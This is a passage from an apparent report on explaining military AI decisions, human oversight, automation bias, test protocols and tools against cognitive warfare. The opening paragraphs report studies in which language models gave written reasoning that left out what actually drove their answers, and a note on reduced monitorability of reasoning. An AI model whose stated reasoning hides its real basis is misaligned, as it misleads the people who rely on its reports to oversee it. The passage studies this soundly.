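The mismatch is harder to notice with language models, because their explanations read like a colleague's reasoning. Suppose a staff officer asks one to compare two supply routes. It recommends the northern route and gives the strength of a bridge as the reason, but it might have chosen that route because she listed it first. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in 2023 by arranging the examples in their prompts so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A wrongly and justified it without mentioning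 the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into their questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about 25 per cent of the time.

Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) discusses reduced monitorability, which broadly means that people can learn less about what a model is doing by reading its reasoning.

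The officer can still use the answer if she treats the stated reasons as claims about the world rather than a record of what the model did. She can check the bridge's load limit in an engineer's report without knowing why the model mentioned it. She can also list the routes in the opposite order and ask again to see whether the recommendation changes. But an investigator should not accept the stated reasons as evidence of why the model recommended a route. He needs the original prompt, the documents the model received and the exact model version so that he can repeat the request with changes.

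### What military use changes

People read about four words a second. If a soldier has ten seconds and needs six of them to look at the truck, she can read about 16 words. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID Working Group, 2025), a European Defence Agency case study, describes a harder case in which a drone operator is attacking armoured vehicles while the enemy jams her signal. She can steer the drone herself and risk losing the link, or let it finish the attack alone, although dust may cause it to make errors.

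The working group thinks the user needs an estimate of the drone's chance of tracking and hitting the target in those conditions, presented in a way that does not distract her. She cannot abort the attack once the link fails, so any explanation has to reach her before she gives up control. She needs other information earlier, in training, such as whether a drone that loses its target will look for a different one.

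Meerveld and Lindelauf contrast sea and space by the consequences of error as well as by data quality and available time. An underwater vehicle that misclassifies a mine can cost lives or escalate a conflict, so they want confidence levels and fail-safe mechanisms. A satellite collision can leave debris that endangers other operators for a long time, so they emphasise validating the model and keeping records that many parties can use. The contrast is useful but a little too neat, because the movement of debris is also uncertain, as they acknowledge. An operator who can trace every step of a calculation may still be overconfident if nobody shows her its margin of error.

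Secrecy can make an accurate explanation misleading. Suppose the largest contribution to the truck's score came from an intercepted phone call that the soldier isn't cleared to know about. If the software leaves it out, the other features will seem to account for the whole alert, and checking the number plate will seem to settle the matter. The screen could show that a further reason exists, how much it contributed, how old it is and whether someone with clearance has confirmed it. The soldier should also be able to see when two alerts rest on the same source, or she may mistake a repeated rumour for confirmation.

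An attacker who captured a tablet from the checkpoint could read the counterfactual about the number plate and learn how to avoid the alert. The army can keep detailed explanations on a protected server and send the checkpoint only what the soldier needs. But she may then lose the only explanation that included a fact she could check, and opponents could still drive ordinary trucks past the camera to see which ones soldiers stop.

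People in different roles also need different information about the same alert.

| Audience | Question | Form of explanation | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Should I stop this truck, and what can I check first? | Confidence for this road, one main reason, one fact to check | Seconds |
| Commander | Should we keep using the software here, and at what alert level? | Local error rates, typical past cases, known weaknesses | Minutes to days |
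| Legal adviser | On what information would we treat a vehicle as hostile, and is it good enough? | Sources and their reliability, evidence for and against, what the software cannot detect | Days in planning, minutes during an operation |
| Investigator | What did the system receive and display, and who knew what? | Complete log, exact software version, a copy for repeating the calculation | Weeks to months |
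| Engineer or certifier | Does the software respond to the right features? | Tests that change one feature at a time, attributions over many cases | Weeks before use, and again after updates |

The log has to include what appeared on the soldier's screen as well as what the software computed. Otherwise an investigator might hold her responsible for information she was never shown. The driver also has a claim to an explanation, though a detailed one could help attackers.

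### Evidence instead of a recommendation

All these explanations concern an alert that the software has already raised. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) instead proposes evaluative AI, in which the software first offers evidence for and against several hypotheses and a person then draws the conclusion. He accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

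One technique for this is the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight = ln [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies this technique to images and shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

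In the truck example, suppose 60 per cent of attackers' vehicles sit low on their springs, compared with 20 per cent of all others. Sitting low then has a weight of ln 3, or 1.1, for "attacker". If 50 per cent of delivery trucks sit low, compared with 15 per cent of other vehicles, its weight for "delivery" is 1.2. The low springs therefore support both hypotheses about equally, but the attribution for the alert showed only that they counted towards "hostile". The soldier should look for evidence that separates the two, such as a builder in the camp who is expecting cement.

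Tests give evaluative AI qualified support. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine when given evidence than when given a recommendation or an explanation alone. But people given evidence were slightly more likely to under-rely on the machine than those given recommendations.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the idea with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. A control group worked without help, while four groups had simulated AI help that was right 70 per cent of the time. Three of those four received recommendations, one plain, one with explanations and one with a way to explore alternatives. The fourth explored the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between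 the five groups.

But the groups differed in how much evidence they required before saying yes. Let *H* be the share of real themes that people accept and *F* the share of false themes they accept, and let *Z* convert each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The threshold is *c* = −0.5[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], and a lower *c* means people require less evidence. Compared with the control group, *c* was 0.19 lower with plain recommendations and 0.34 lower with explanations added. Without recommendations, it was only 0.09 lower, which could be chance.

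Such a shift could matter a good deal at the checkpoint. If the soldier has the study's baseline threshold of 1.16, and her ability to tell hostile trucks from harmless ones, *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), is 1.5, she would recognise about 34 per cent of hostile trucks and wrongly mark 2.8 per cent of harmless ones. If her threshold fell by 0.34, those figures would rise to 47 and 5.8 per cent. The lower threshold is not necessarily worse, since at the baseline she would miss about two thirds of the attackers. But the commander should choose the balance between missed attackers and false alarms, and in this case the design of the screen would have set it.

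Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. Their evidence is weak, because the participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task. A military test would need professionals working under pressure. The design of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) would transfer well. Thirty-five care providers from six hospital systems judged 12 simulated emergencies, some without AI support, some with information that the AI had organised, and some with its recommendations as well.

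Evaluative AI also takes time. Benk and Miller's participants needed 48.5 seconds on average to explore the evidence and decide, compared with 28.9 seconds when given a plain recommendation. The soldier at the checkpoint does not have 20 extra seconds, but an intelligence analyst or a legal adviser often does. But *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

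The right hypothesis may also be missing from the list. If the software considers only attackers and deliveries, more evidence about those two won't suggest that the truck is carrying a wounded man. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proposes letting people add hypotheses and remove irrelevant ones. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that several models with different sources and styles of reasoning could debate the hypotheses. It is a position paper, and models trained on the same data might all leave out the correct hypothesis.

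### Explanations under time pressure

People in a hurry may not look at explanations at all. This was one result of van der Waa and colleagues' 2021 triage experiment, which also produced the findings on delayed consequences and responsibility. The participants were seven health professionals, four with triage experience as volunteers and three from hospitals, although the paper's introduction calls them ambulance nurses.

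Each participant first assigned 16 simulated patients to intensive care, a ward or home without help. They then received 16 new patients under each of three designs. In the first, an artificial agent gave advice. In the second, it divided the patients between itself and the participant, who could overrule the division. In the third, it made every decision while the participant watched. Participants could read explanations of the agent's behaviour. The researchers asked them to think aloud and interviewed them after each round.

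Five participants ranked the advisory design first, and six liked the autonomous one least. Participants said afterwards that the explanations were useful, but they had seldom read them during the task. One said of the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Several wanted pictures instead of text.

Participants usually asked for an explanation when they disagreed with the agent. That is sensible when time is short, but nobody examines the reasons when the human and the machine make the same mistake. Disagreement did not protect much against mistakes either, because many participants changed their decision when the advice differed from their own view. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best".

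In fact, the advice came from ten non-experts, who had judged the patients without any limit on the number of beds. The explanations also did not match how the agent chose its recommendations. It recommended whichever available option most of the ten had chosen, but the researchers wrote the explanations by hand from what the ten said had influenced them. One sentence about where the advice came from might have been more useful than any of the explanations.

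The experiment had seven participants, who all tried the designs in the same order, so it cannot show how often explanations go unread. Two participants also found the pace unrealistically fast. But leaving explanations out is not obviously safer. In a student thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, participants in a pandemic triage task did not correct for the bias of an agent that gave no explanations, though this result alone does not show that explanations would have helped.

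*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a larger experiment, in which 72 people fought simulated fires with an agent that allocated decisions. The agent's messages contained no extra information, the contribution of each feature, or the possible consequences of a decision. Moral trust and meaningful human control were higher with a less autonomous agent, consistent with the triage participants' preferences.

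### Explanations after an error

Designers also use explanations to restore trust after a machine has made a mistake. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, tested this with 66 participants, most of them students, in a game resembling a first-person shooter. An agent reported no enemies ahead, but an enemy then appeared, and the agent admitted that its advice had been wrong. One group also heard an explanation, which was that the agent had misclassified the enemy because he carried an allied weapon. A second group heard an apology ("I am really sorry"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard neither.

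Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error and then recovered to 4.44. The recovery was statistically significant only in the group that heard both an expression of regret and an explanation. Regret alone narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), and an explanation alone had no clear effect (p = 0.142).

Kox and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that expressing regret was crucial for restoring trust. Before any apology, the group that would hear both messages had lost more trust than the groups that would hear only one, so it had more to regain. The group that heard neither message ended with higher trust than the group that heard both. The type of apology also made no significant difference to people's willingness to follow the agent's next advice, although that measure is itself in doubt because the paper reports an average of 6.09 on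 what it calls a six-point scale.

In a 2022 study by Kox and colleagues, 64 civilians and 65 military participants watched videos of a house search in which a drone gave advice. Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated how certain it was. Among the civilians, stated uncertainty also reduced the loss of trust after an error, and an apology with an explanation helped trust recover. Neither effect appeared among the military participants. This does not prove that soldiers respond differently, because an effect can be significant in one sample and not in another by chance. But it is a reason not to assume that apologies that worked in experiments with students will also work with soldiers.

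In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) studied trust in machines that make trade-offs. Participants in a simulated military mission followed a virtual human or robot partner into danger. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Both explanations restored trust in the partner's ability, but only the explanation of an error also restored trust in its benevolence and integrity. The results did not differ between human and robot partners.

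Restoring trust is the wrong aim if the machine does not deserve it. After the 2021 game, some participants said that the explanation had made them suspicious because they now knew that the agent was working at the limit of its abilities, and they may have been right to be suspicious. If a soldier learns from an explanation that the software can mistake an enemy carrying an allied weapon for an ally, which she could not learn from an apology, she should trust it less wherever the enemy has captured such weapons.

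The 2025 result gives designers an incentive to misrepresent a choice as an error, because doing so could restore more trust. With an accurate explanation, the soldier would know that the robot had put speed before her safety. She would have good reason to complain to whoever set that priority, so the explanation should include that person's name or role.

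## Testing whether people remain in control

An accurate explanation helps only if the soldier notices when the machine is wrong. Designers cannot tell this from their plans, so they have to test the system by watching people and the machine work together. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures: whether people feel in control, whether they can make the moral decisions they are responsible for, and whether the team's behaviour matches its members' values.

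### Three measures of control

Testers measure experienced control with questionnaires and interviews, which can show designers what people are missing. In TNO's virtual-reality trial, for example, soldiers felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight. But people can feel in control when they are not. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing may believe that she stopped the traffic. People may also feel no control over a drone that is still flying within limits they set months ago. Testers could check the questionnaire by giving some participants an override button that does nothing. If those participants report as much control as those with a working button, their answers are poor evidence of actual control.

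Moral ability means having enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well and to understand the decision's moral implications. To test it in real-time control, testers can pause a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask where the civilians are and what the machine will do next. For prior control, they can compare the situations a rule's author foresaw with those that arose. However, a good score shows only what a person could do. A soldier who answers every question correctly may still approve the next alert without checking it, and the pause itself may have made her more attentive.

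For the third measure, van Diggelen and colleagues suggest asking team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate, since a person's values, unlike a written guideline, can't be consulted beforehand. But hindsight distorts the answers. People tend to approve of a risky decision that turned out well and condemn the same decision if someone died, so testers should ask before they reveal the outcome. The measure also uses the team's own values as the standard. If a unit cares little about the privacy of the civilians it films, its members may be content with a drone that films everyone. Lawyers and people who can speak for those civilians should therefore judge the same decisions.

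### Counting the errors people accept

Behavioural measures depend less on self-reports. In a hypothetical test, a soldier sees 200 vehicles, each either hostile or harmless. A machine classifies every vehicle, getting 160 right, and the soldier accepts or rejects each answer.

| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Machine wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |

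She accepts 28 of the machine's 40 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 70 per cent, and rejects 10 of its 160 right answers, an under-reliance rate of about 6 per cent. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. Her check therefore corrects 12 errors and introduces 10, so the team gets 162 of the 200 cases right, or 81 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the machine alone. The check adds almost nothing here, but with so few cases, its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

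Let *p* be the machine's accuracy, *o* the rate of over-reliance and *u* the rate of under-reliance. The team's accuracy is then

*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

The person improves on the machine only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, that is, if (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *pu*. This becomes harder as the machine improves. If the machine were right 95 per cent of the time and her two rates stayed the same, the team would be right about 91 per cent of the time, which is worse than the machine alone.

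Accuracy treats all errors alike, though. If the soldier's 12 corrections spared innocent drivers whom the machine had marked as hostile, and the 10 correct answers she changed to wrong ones only delayed some deliveries, her check was well worth having. The table also does not show how accurate she would have been alone. If she scores 85 per cent unaided, the machine has made her less accurate. The formula fails when there are more than two options, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the team may even settle on an answer that neither the person nor the machine first proposed.

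### Labels on a gunner's screen

Vision AI is software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether these labels change decisions to shoot. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 in a first round in August 2024 and the other 27 in a second that September. Only four had combat experience.

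Each participant played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. Participants learned in the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so they had to identify hostile intent before firing. In each clip, which lasted about 20 seconds, an actor appeared and eventually produced an object. In one series the object was a rifle or a camera, and the actor wore military or civilian clothes. In the other it was a gun or a phone, and the actor was a man or a woman. Each version appeared with a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, and each participant saw 12 of the resulting 24 clips. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone who produced a rifle or gun and to spare anyone who produced a camera or phone. The test therefore mostly measured object recognition, which is only part of an ethical decision.

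In the first round the labels made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need them, so they darkened and blurred it for the second round. Accuracy fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect. With clear footage, participants decided correctly in 78.6 per cent of cases with correct labels, 75.9 per cent with incorrect labels and 78.2 per cent without labels. (The paper attributes these figures to the camera-and-rifle clips, but they fit the average for all clips, and the paper puts the error rate for the camera-and-rifle clips at 38.9 per cent.)

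The object the person held mattered far more. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that, with clear footage and an incorrect label, participants would decide correctly about a uniformed person with a rifle 94 per cent of the time. If the same person held an unusually shaped camera, the estimate fell to 32 per cent, or 20 per cent with blurred footage, meaning that most participants would have shot the person.

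Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to fire. They report that, with clear footage, 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct when the trainees should have held fire, and 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. But half the clips called for each choice, so these figures would give an overall accuracy of about 82.5 per cent, not 77.6. The figures do fit if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9 per cent of the decisions to shoot were. In that case, the trainees fired in about 68 per cent of the clips, and nearly a third of their shots hit someone holding a camera or phone. That would mean they were too quick to shoot, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

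Participants were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, and more confident with blurred footage than clear footage. Confidence in a decision is not quite the same as feeling in control of a machine, but the result is a reason not to rely on self-reports.

The study's main weakness is that half of its labels were wrong. Such labels are no more accurate than a coin toss, so participants were right to ignore them. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. The researchers suggest using labels that are 80 per cent reliable in future experiments. They also acknowledge that the clips reused the same actors and that some participants felt no urgency. The sample of 27 people is too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the blurred clips, the model's estimate for a uniformed person with a rifle was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and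 70 per cent with no label.

The researchers infer that some of the ethical concern about vision AI is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded. But the experiment gives little support to either claim about a system that is usually right, which is the kind an army would want to buy and its soldiers would be most tempted to trust.

### Automation bias in civilians and cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the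 adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People who knew little about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with some knowledge and experience and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. The pattern is suggestive, but changing an answer does not by itself show bias, because half the advice was correct. There were also very few people at the expert end, and only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

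In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The analysis covered only cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer during the easier rounds, when participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves.

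Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these cases and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These are shares of all the cases, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they understate both kinds of error. In the researchers' model, the chance of following wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Combined with the number of cases, these figures imply that cadets rejected roughly four fifths of the corrections they should have accepted, and civilians nearly nine tenths. Under-reliance was therefore a much bigger problem than over-reliance in both groups.

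Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but accept that they cannot prove it. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, while civilians responded to both in nearly the same way, which supports this explanation. But the cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than chance. The statistical model adjusts for this gap, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the other differences between cadets and civilians. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

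Neither experiment measured errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The advice was wrong half the time, as in the Australian study. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So the cadets' low error rate might not last if they spent six months using software that is nearly always right.

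### Whether the team beats its better member

Outside the military, there are enough experiments to compare human-AI teams with people and AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 of them. On average, the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

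According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the results, teams did 0.46 standard deviations better than their better member where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse where the AI was better. The 200-case formula predicts this pattern, but the average hides it. People who are good at a task can presumably also tell when the AI is wrong.

Most of the AI in those experiments predates generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and self-updating successor to the 2024 analysis, includes many newer systems, but its results are similar. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the studies tested the AI by itself. Without that baseline, a study can show that AI helps people but not whether the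 team does worse than the AI alone.

The results also vary widely between studies, so the average does not show how well a particular team will perform. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from both a conventional algorithm and a language model did about 10 per cent better than the better of two alternatives: people with only the algorithm, and the language model with the algorithm but no person. Human-machine teams can therefore work well, but designers have to show that their particular team does.

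These averages don't justify taking people out of military decisions wherever the machine scores higher. The experiments mostly use tasks with answers that researchers can mark, and many moral decisions have no such answer. A machine may also score worse against an opponent who adapts, and someone still has to be responsible for the result. But the averages do give an army reason not to assume that adding a human check makes a system safer. If the check corrects no more errors than it introduces, the army should redesign it or stop citing it as a safeguard.

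### What the Patriot incidents add

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They also cite human failures and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

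A more accurate algorithm would have helped, but perhaps less than expected. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that friendly flights had outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. If software mistook 1 friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would still raise about four false alarms for every real missile. The crew's response would then depend on their training, their doctrine and what they could see on their screens.

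The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. With the same software, a crew who had practised on false alarms might have recognised one. A doctrine for skies full of friendly aircraft could have required them to hold fire on a lone track unless it was clearly heading for something they had to protect. A better display could have shown them that the track was also consistent with an aircraft returning to base. The Defense Science Board recommended changing software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

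A test must include cases in which crews should overrule the software and cases in which they should not, because crews can also err by distrusting it. Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* disaster as a case of under-reliance, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. On either account, the crew would have done better to believe the system.

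### A test protocol

Suppose an army wants to test software that warns soldiers at a checkpoint about hostile vehicles. Testers should measure how well the soldiers and the software each perform alone, and how well they perform together. All three arrangements should face equally difficult cases, and the order should vary so that practice does not favour one of them. In some trials, soldiers should give their own answer before they see the software's. This shows whether the advice changed their minds, but it also makes them think before they see the advice, so other trials should present it as it will appear in use.

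The testers then plant errors. If the software is normally right 95 per cent of the time, it should be right equally often in the test, or soldiers will learn to distrust it as the Australian trainees did. A session of 100 vehicles then contains only five errors, so the testers need many soldiers. In some of the errors, a hostile vehicle should pass without an alert. Others should resemble the software's known failures, such as those caused by dust or darkness.

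Time pressure should match the busiest minutes of a real shift. Testers could give soldiers 60, 20 and then 6 seconds per vehicle and note when they begin to accept almost everything. They should also run some sessions for hours, because testing rested participants on short clips doesn't show how tired ones would decide.

Testers should cut the link to machines that operate at a distance without warning the operator. In the TAID Working Group's drone case, the operator may not know why the connection failed or whether the drone is still heading for its target. Testers can ask her what she believes the drone is doing and compare her answer with its log. While the link still works, they should also ask her which mode the drone is in and whether she can take back control. If she often gets these questions wrong, she isn't in control, even if she says in the questionnaire that she is.

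An opponent who follows a fixed script will make any system look better than it is. A red team should see the results after each round and change its tactics, for example by disguising its vehicles or sending harmless ones that trigger alerts until the soldiers stop responding. The army will learn more from the score in the fourth round than from the score in the first. The red team should attack the soldiers' habits as well as the software, because a single learned habit, such as ignoring alerts, can be enough to let a bomb through.

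Before the first trial, the testers have to define failure in writing. They might require soldiers to accept fewer than 20 per cent of wrong alerts. The soldier in the 200-case example, who accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers, would fail. If 100 soldiers each face one wrong alert and no more than 13 accept it, the army can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 20 per cent. One hundred alerts shared among five soldiers would be weaker evidence, because one careless person could account for most of the mistakes.

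To pass, the team should also make fewer grave errors than either the soldiers or the software alone, with "grave" defined before the test. The criterion should state what happens if the team fails, such as a redesign, a narrower moral operational design domain or cancellation. Otherwise a ministry that has already paid for the system will be tempted to decide afterwards that 25 per cent was acceptable. A pass applies only to the software version the army tested.

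Even a demanding simulator leaves out much of what makes combat hard. Participants probably expect the planted errors. They have not recently lost a friend, and they won't have to live with having shot a child. Fear in combat might make them more careful than they were in the laboratory, or it might make them shoot sooner. A test of a few days also can't reveal long-term loss of skill or what a real enemy will invent.

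A failure in the simulator is stronger evidence than a pass. If soldiers accept most of the machine's mistakes in a quiet room, an army has little reason to expect them to do better under fire. If they catch nearly all the mistakes, the army has grounds for a limited trial in similar conditions, where soldiers can still stop vehicles and check them before anyone shoots.

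## What a tool against cognitive warfare does and how often it errs

Errors are hard to count in the lab's other main case, AI-based methods against cognitive warfare. Soldiers at a checkpoint can search a truck to find out whether the software was right, but people who defend a country against online manipulation can seldom check in this way. An account that the software marks as part of a hostile campaign may belong to a foreign agent, a local crank or a student with strong opinions.

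### What the term covers

Cognitive warfare is hostile activity meant to change how people think, decide and act. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a report from the alliance's chief scientist that does not state an official position, calls it the fight for "cognitive superiority". NATO has recently approved a formal concept that uses the same definition, according to Small Wars Journal.

Several older terms overlap with cognitive warfare. Propaganda is one-sided communication that promotes a cause. In psychological operations, armed forces communicate with approved audiences to influence their attitudes and behaviour. Information operations coordinate such activities with other military efforts to affect an adversary's will, understanding and capability. The NATO report treats cognitive warfare as broader than all of these. Attackers can use any means, including physical force. They need not be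 soldiers or choose a specific audience, and they may want to cause chaos more than to spread any particular belief.

*The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (Krewson, 2025) gives an example that supports the broad term. Between 2019 and 2021, insurgents in northern Mozambique spread fabricated footage and false claims of captured territory, which led people to flee their towns before any attack. The insurgents also assassinated local leaders and struck energy infrastructure, which made the rumours easier to believe, so an analyst who studied only the messages would have missed much of the campaign.

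Nilsson, Haga and Hellström (2026) doubt that the term "cognitive warfare" adds anything, and suspect that it is mainly useful for raising awareness and securing funding. Their review, *Definitional ambiguity in cognitive warfare*, covers 52 publications that use the term. Only three were mainly empirical, and 19 did not distinguish cognitive warfare from anything else. Those that did usually said that cognitive warfare concerns how people process messages, while information warfare concerns the messages themselves. Nilsson and colleagues reply that psychological warfare already meant this in the 1940s, when Paul Linebarger defined it as applying psychology to the conduct of war.

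Girodano (2026), who worked on NATO's first studies of cognitive warfare, denies in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* that it is merely "PSYOPS with better tools". In *Cognitive warfare*, Deppe and Schaal (2024) count an attack as cognitive warfare only if it seeks to alter people's thinking, belongs to a hostile contest for power, and uses technology to enable or amplify its effects, which would exclude a whispered rumour.

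The sceptics are right that claims about cognitive warfare go further than the evidence supports. Krewson, for instance, treats the aftermath of the August 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, Syria, as one of the clearest examples. Russian outlets spread doubt about who was responsible, and the United States called off its planned strikes. But the British parliament had also voted against taking part, so we can't tell from the outcome how much the Russian campaign contributed.

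A more practical problem for designers is that the definitions depend on purpose, which software cannot observe. One publication in the Swedish review gives the example of a cyberattack on a bank. If the attackers want money, it is a crime, but if they publicise the attack to make customers doubt that the bank is safe, it could be cognitive warfare. The network traffic might be identical in both cases. A tool therefore has to look for observable signs, such as false identities, automation and coordination between accounts, though all of these also occur when no hostile state is involved.

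### The false naming of a student in Sydney

*Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real case of this uncertainty. One of its four authors works at TNO and the other three at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The paper is separate from the ELSA Lab's own early-warning case, for which 4TU.Ethics gives no design or results.

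On 13 April 2024 Joel Cauchi stabbed six people to death in a shopping centre at Bondi Junction in Sydney, and a police inspector shot him dead. He was "floridly psychotic" at the time, according to Inside State Government's *NSW Govt considers Bondi Junction stabbing inquest recommendations* (2026). Before the police named him, many people online believed the killer was Ben Cohen, a 20-year-old Jewish student who had nothing to do with the attack.

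*Benjamin Cohen was falsely accused of the Bondi Junction stabbings* (Nguyen and Workman, 2024) reconstructs how the accusation spread. At 6:59 pm an account on X with 37 followers named Cohen as the attacker. Two other accounts with fewer than 100 followers each repeated the name within 33 minutes. At 11 pm Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin influencer who was living in the Russian consulate in Sydney to avoid arrest, posted it too, and more than 400,000 people saw his post. His paid subscription, which gives posts priority in other users' feeds, probably helped the post spread, according to the BBC's *Sydney mall attack*.

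Mentions of Cohen in connection with the attack rose from 125 to more than 72,000, although many of these were attempts to correct the claim. The network 7 News named Cohen as the attacker at 6:15 the next morning. The police identified Cauchi as the attacker at 8:38. The network apologised and blamed human error. Mackay (2024) reports in *Ben Cohen calls for police to prosecute social media users* that Cohen later reached a confidential settlement with the network and asked the police to consider prosecuting social media users who had wilfully misidentified him.

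Journalists have established this sequence, but not whether anyone organised it. The first account had few followers, a short history and no credible link to a place, which Marc Owen Jones, an expert on digital disinformation, saw as signs of a propaganda operation. Van Diggelen and colleagues go further and write that the disinformation "bore the hallmarks of a well-coordinated operation informed by a higher strategy". This is an inference, as they present no evidence of instructions, payments or contact between the accounts.

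Other reports do not settle where the claim originated. Nguyen and Workman write that it is unconfirmed why Cohen's name first came up, and the BBC found it hard to establish where the accounts were based. The BBC describes the source as a small account that posted almost exclusively anti-Israel content, while *Benjamin Cohen Was NOT Sydney Mall Attacker* (Malashenko, 2024) traces the claim to an account that described itself as aligned with a Russian state outlet.

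Boikov's behaviour looks more like opportunism than a plan to blame Cohen. Earlier that evening he had blamed a character from a television comedy and claimed that the police commissioner had confirmed it. Three minutes after his widely seen post about Cohen, he gave his Telegram followers a different name, with a photograph that journalists traced to a pornographic website. He might simply have planned to sow confusion, but that theory is hard to test because almost any behaviour would fit it. Van Diggelen and colleagues seem to merge two falsehoods when they list Boikov's account among those claiming that police had confirmed the attacker was Jewish.

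The case shows the limits of a tool that looks for fake accounts. The three small accounts may have been fake, but most of the claim's reach and credibility came from Boikov and 7 News, whose identities were real. Removing the small accounts at 8 pm might have stopped the rumour if nobody else had copied the name by then. A call from the network to the police before the broadcast would have been a more reliable safeguard.

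### What the defending team does

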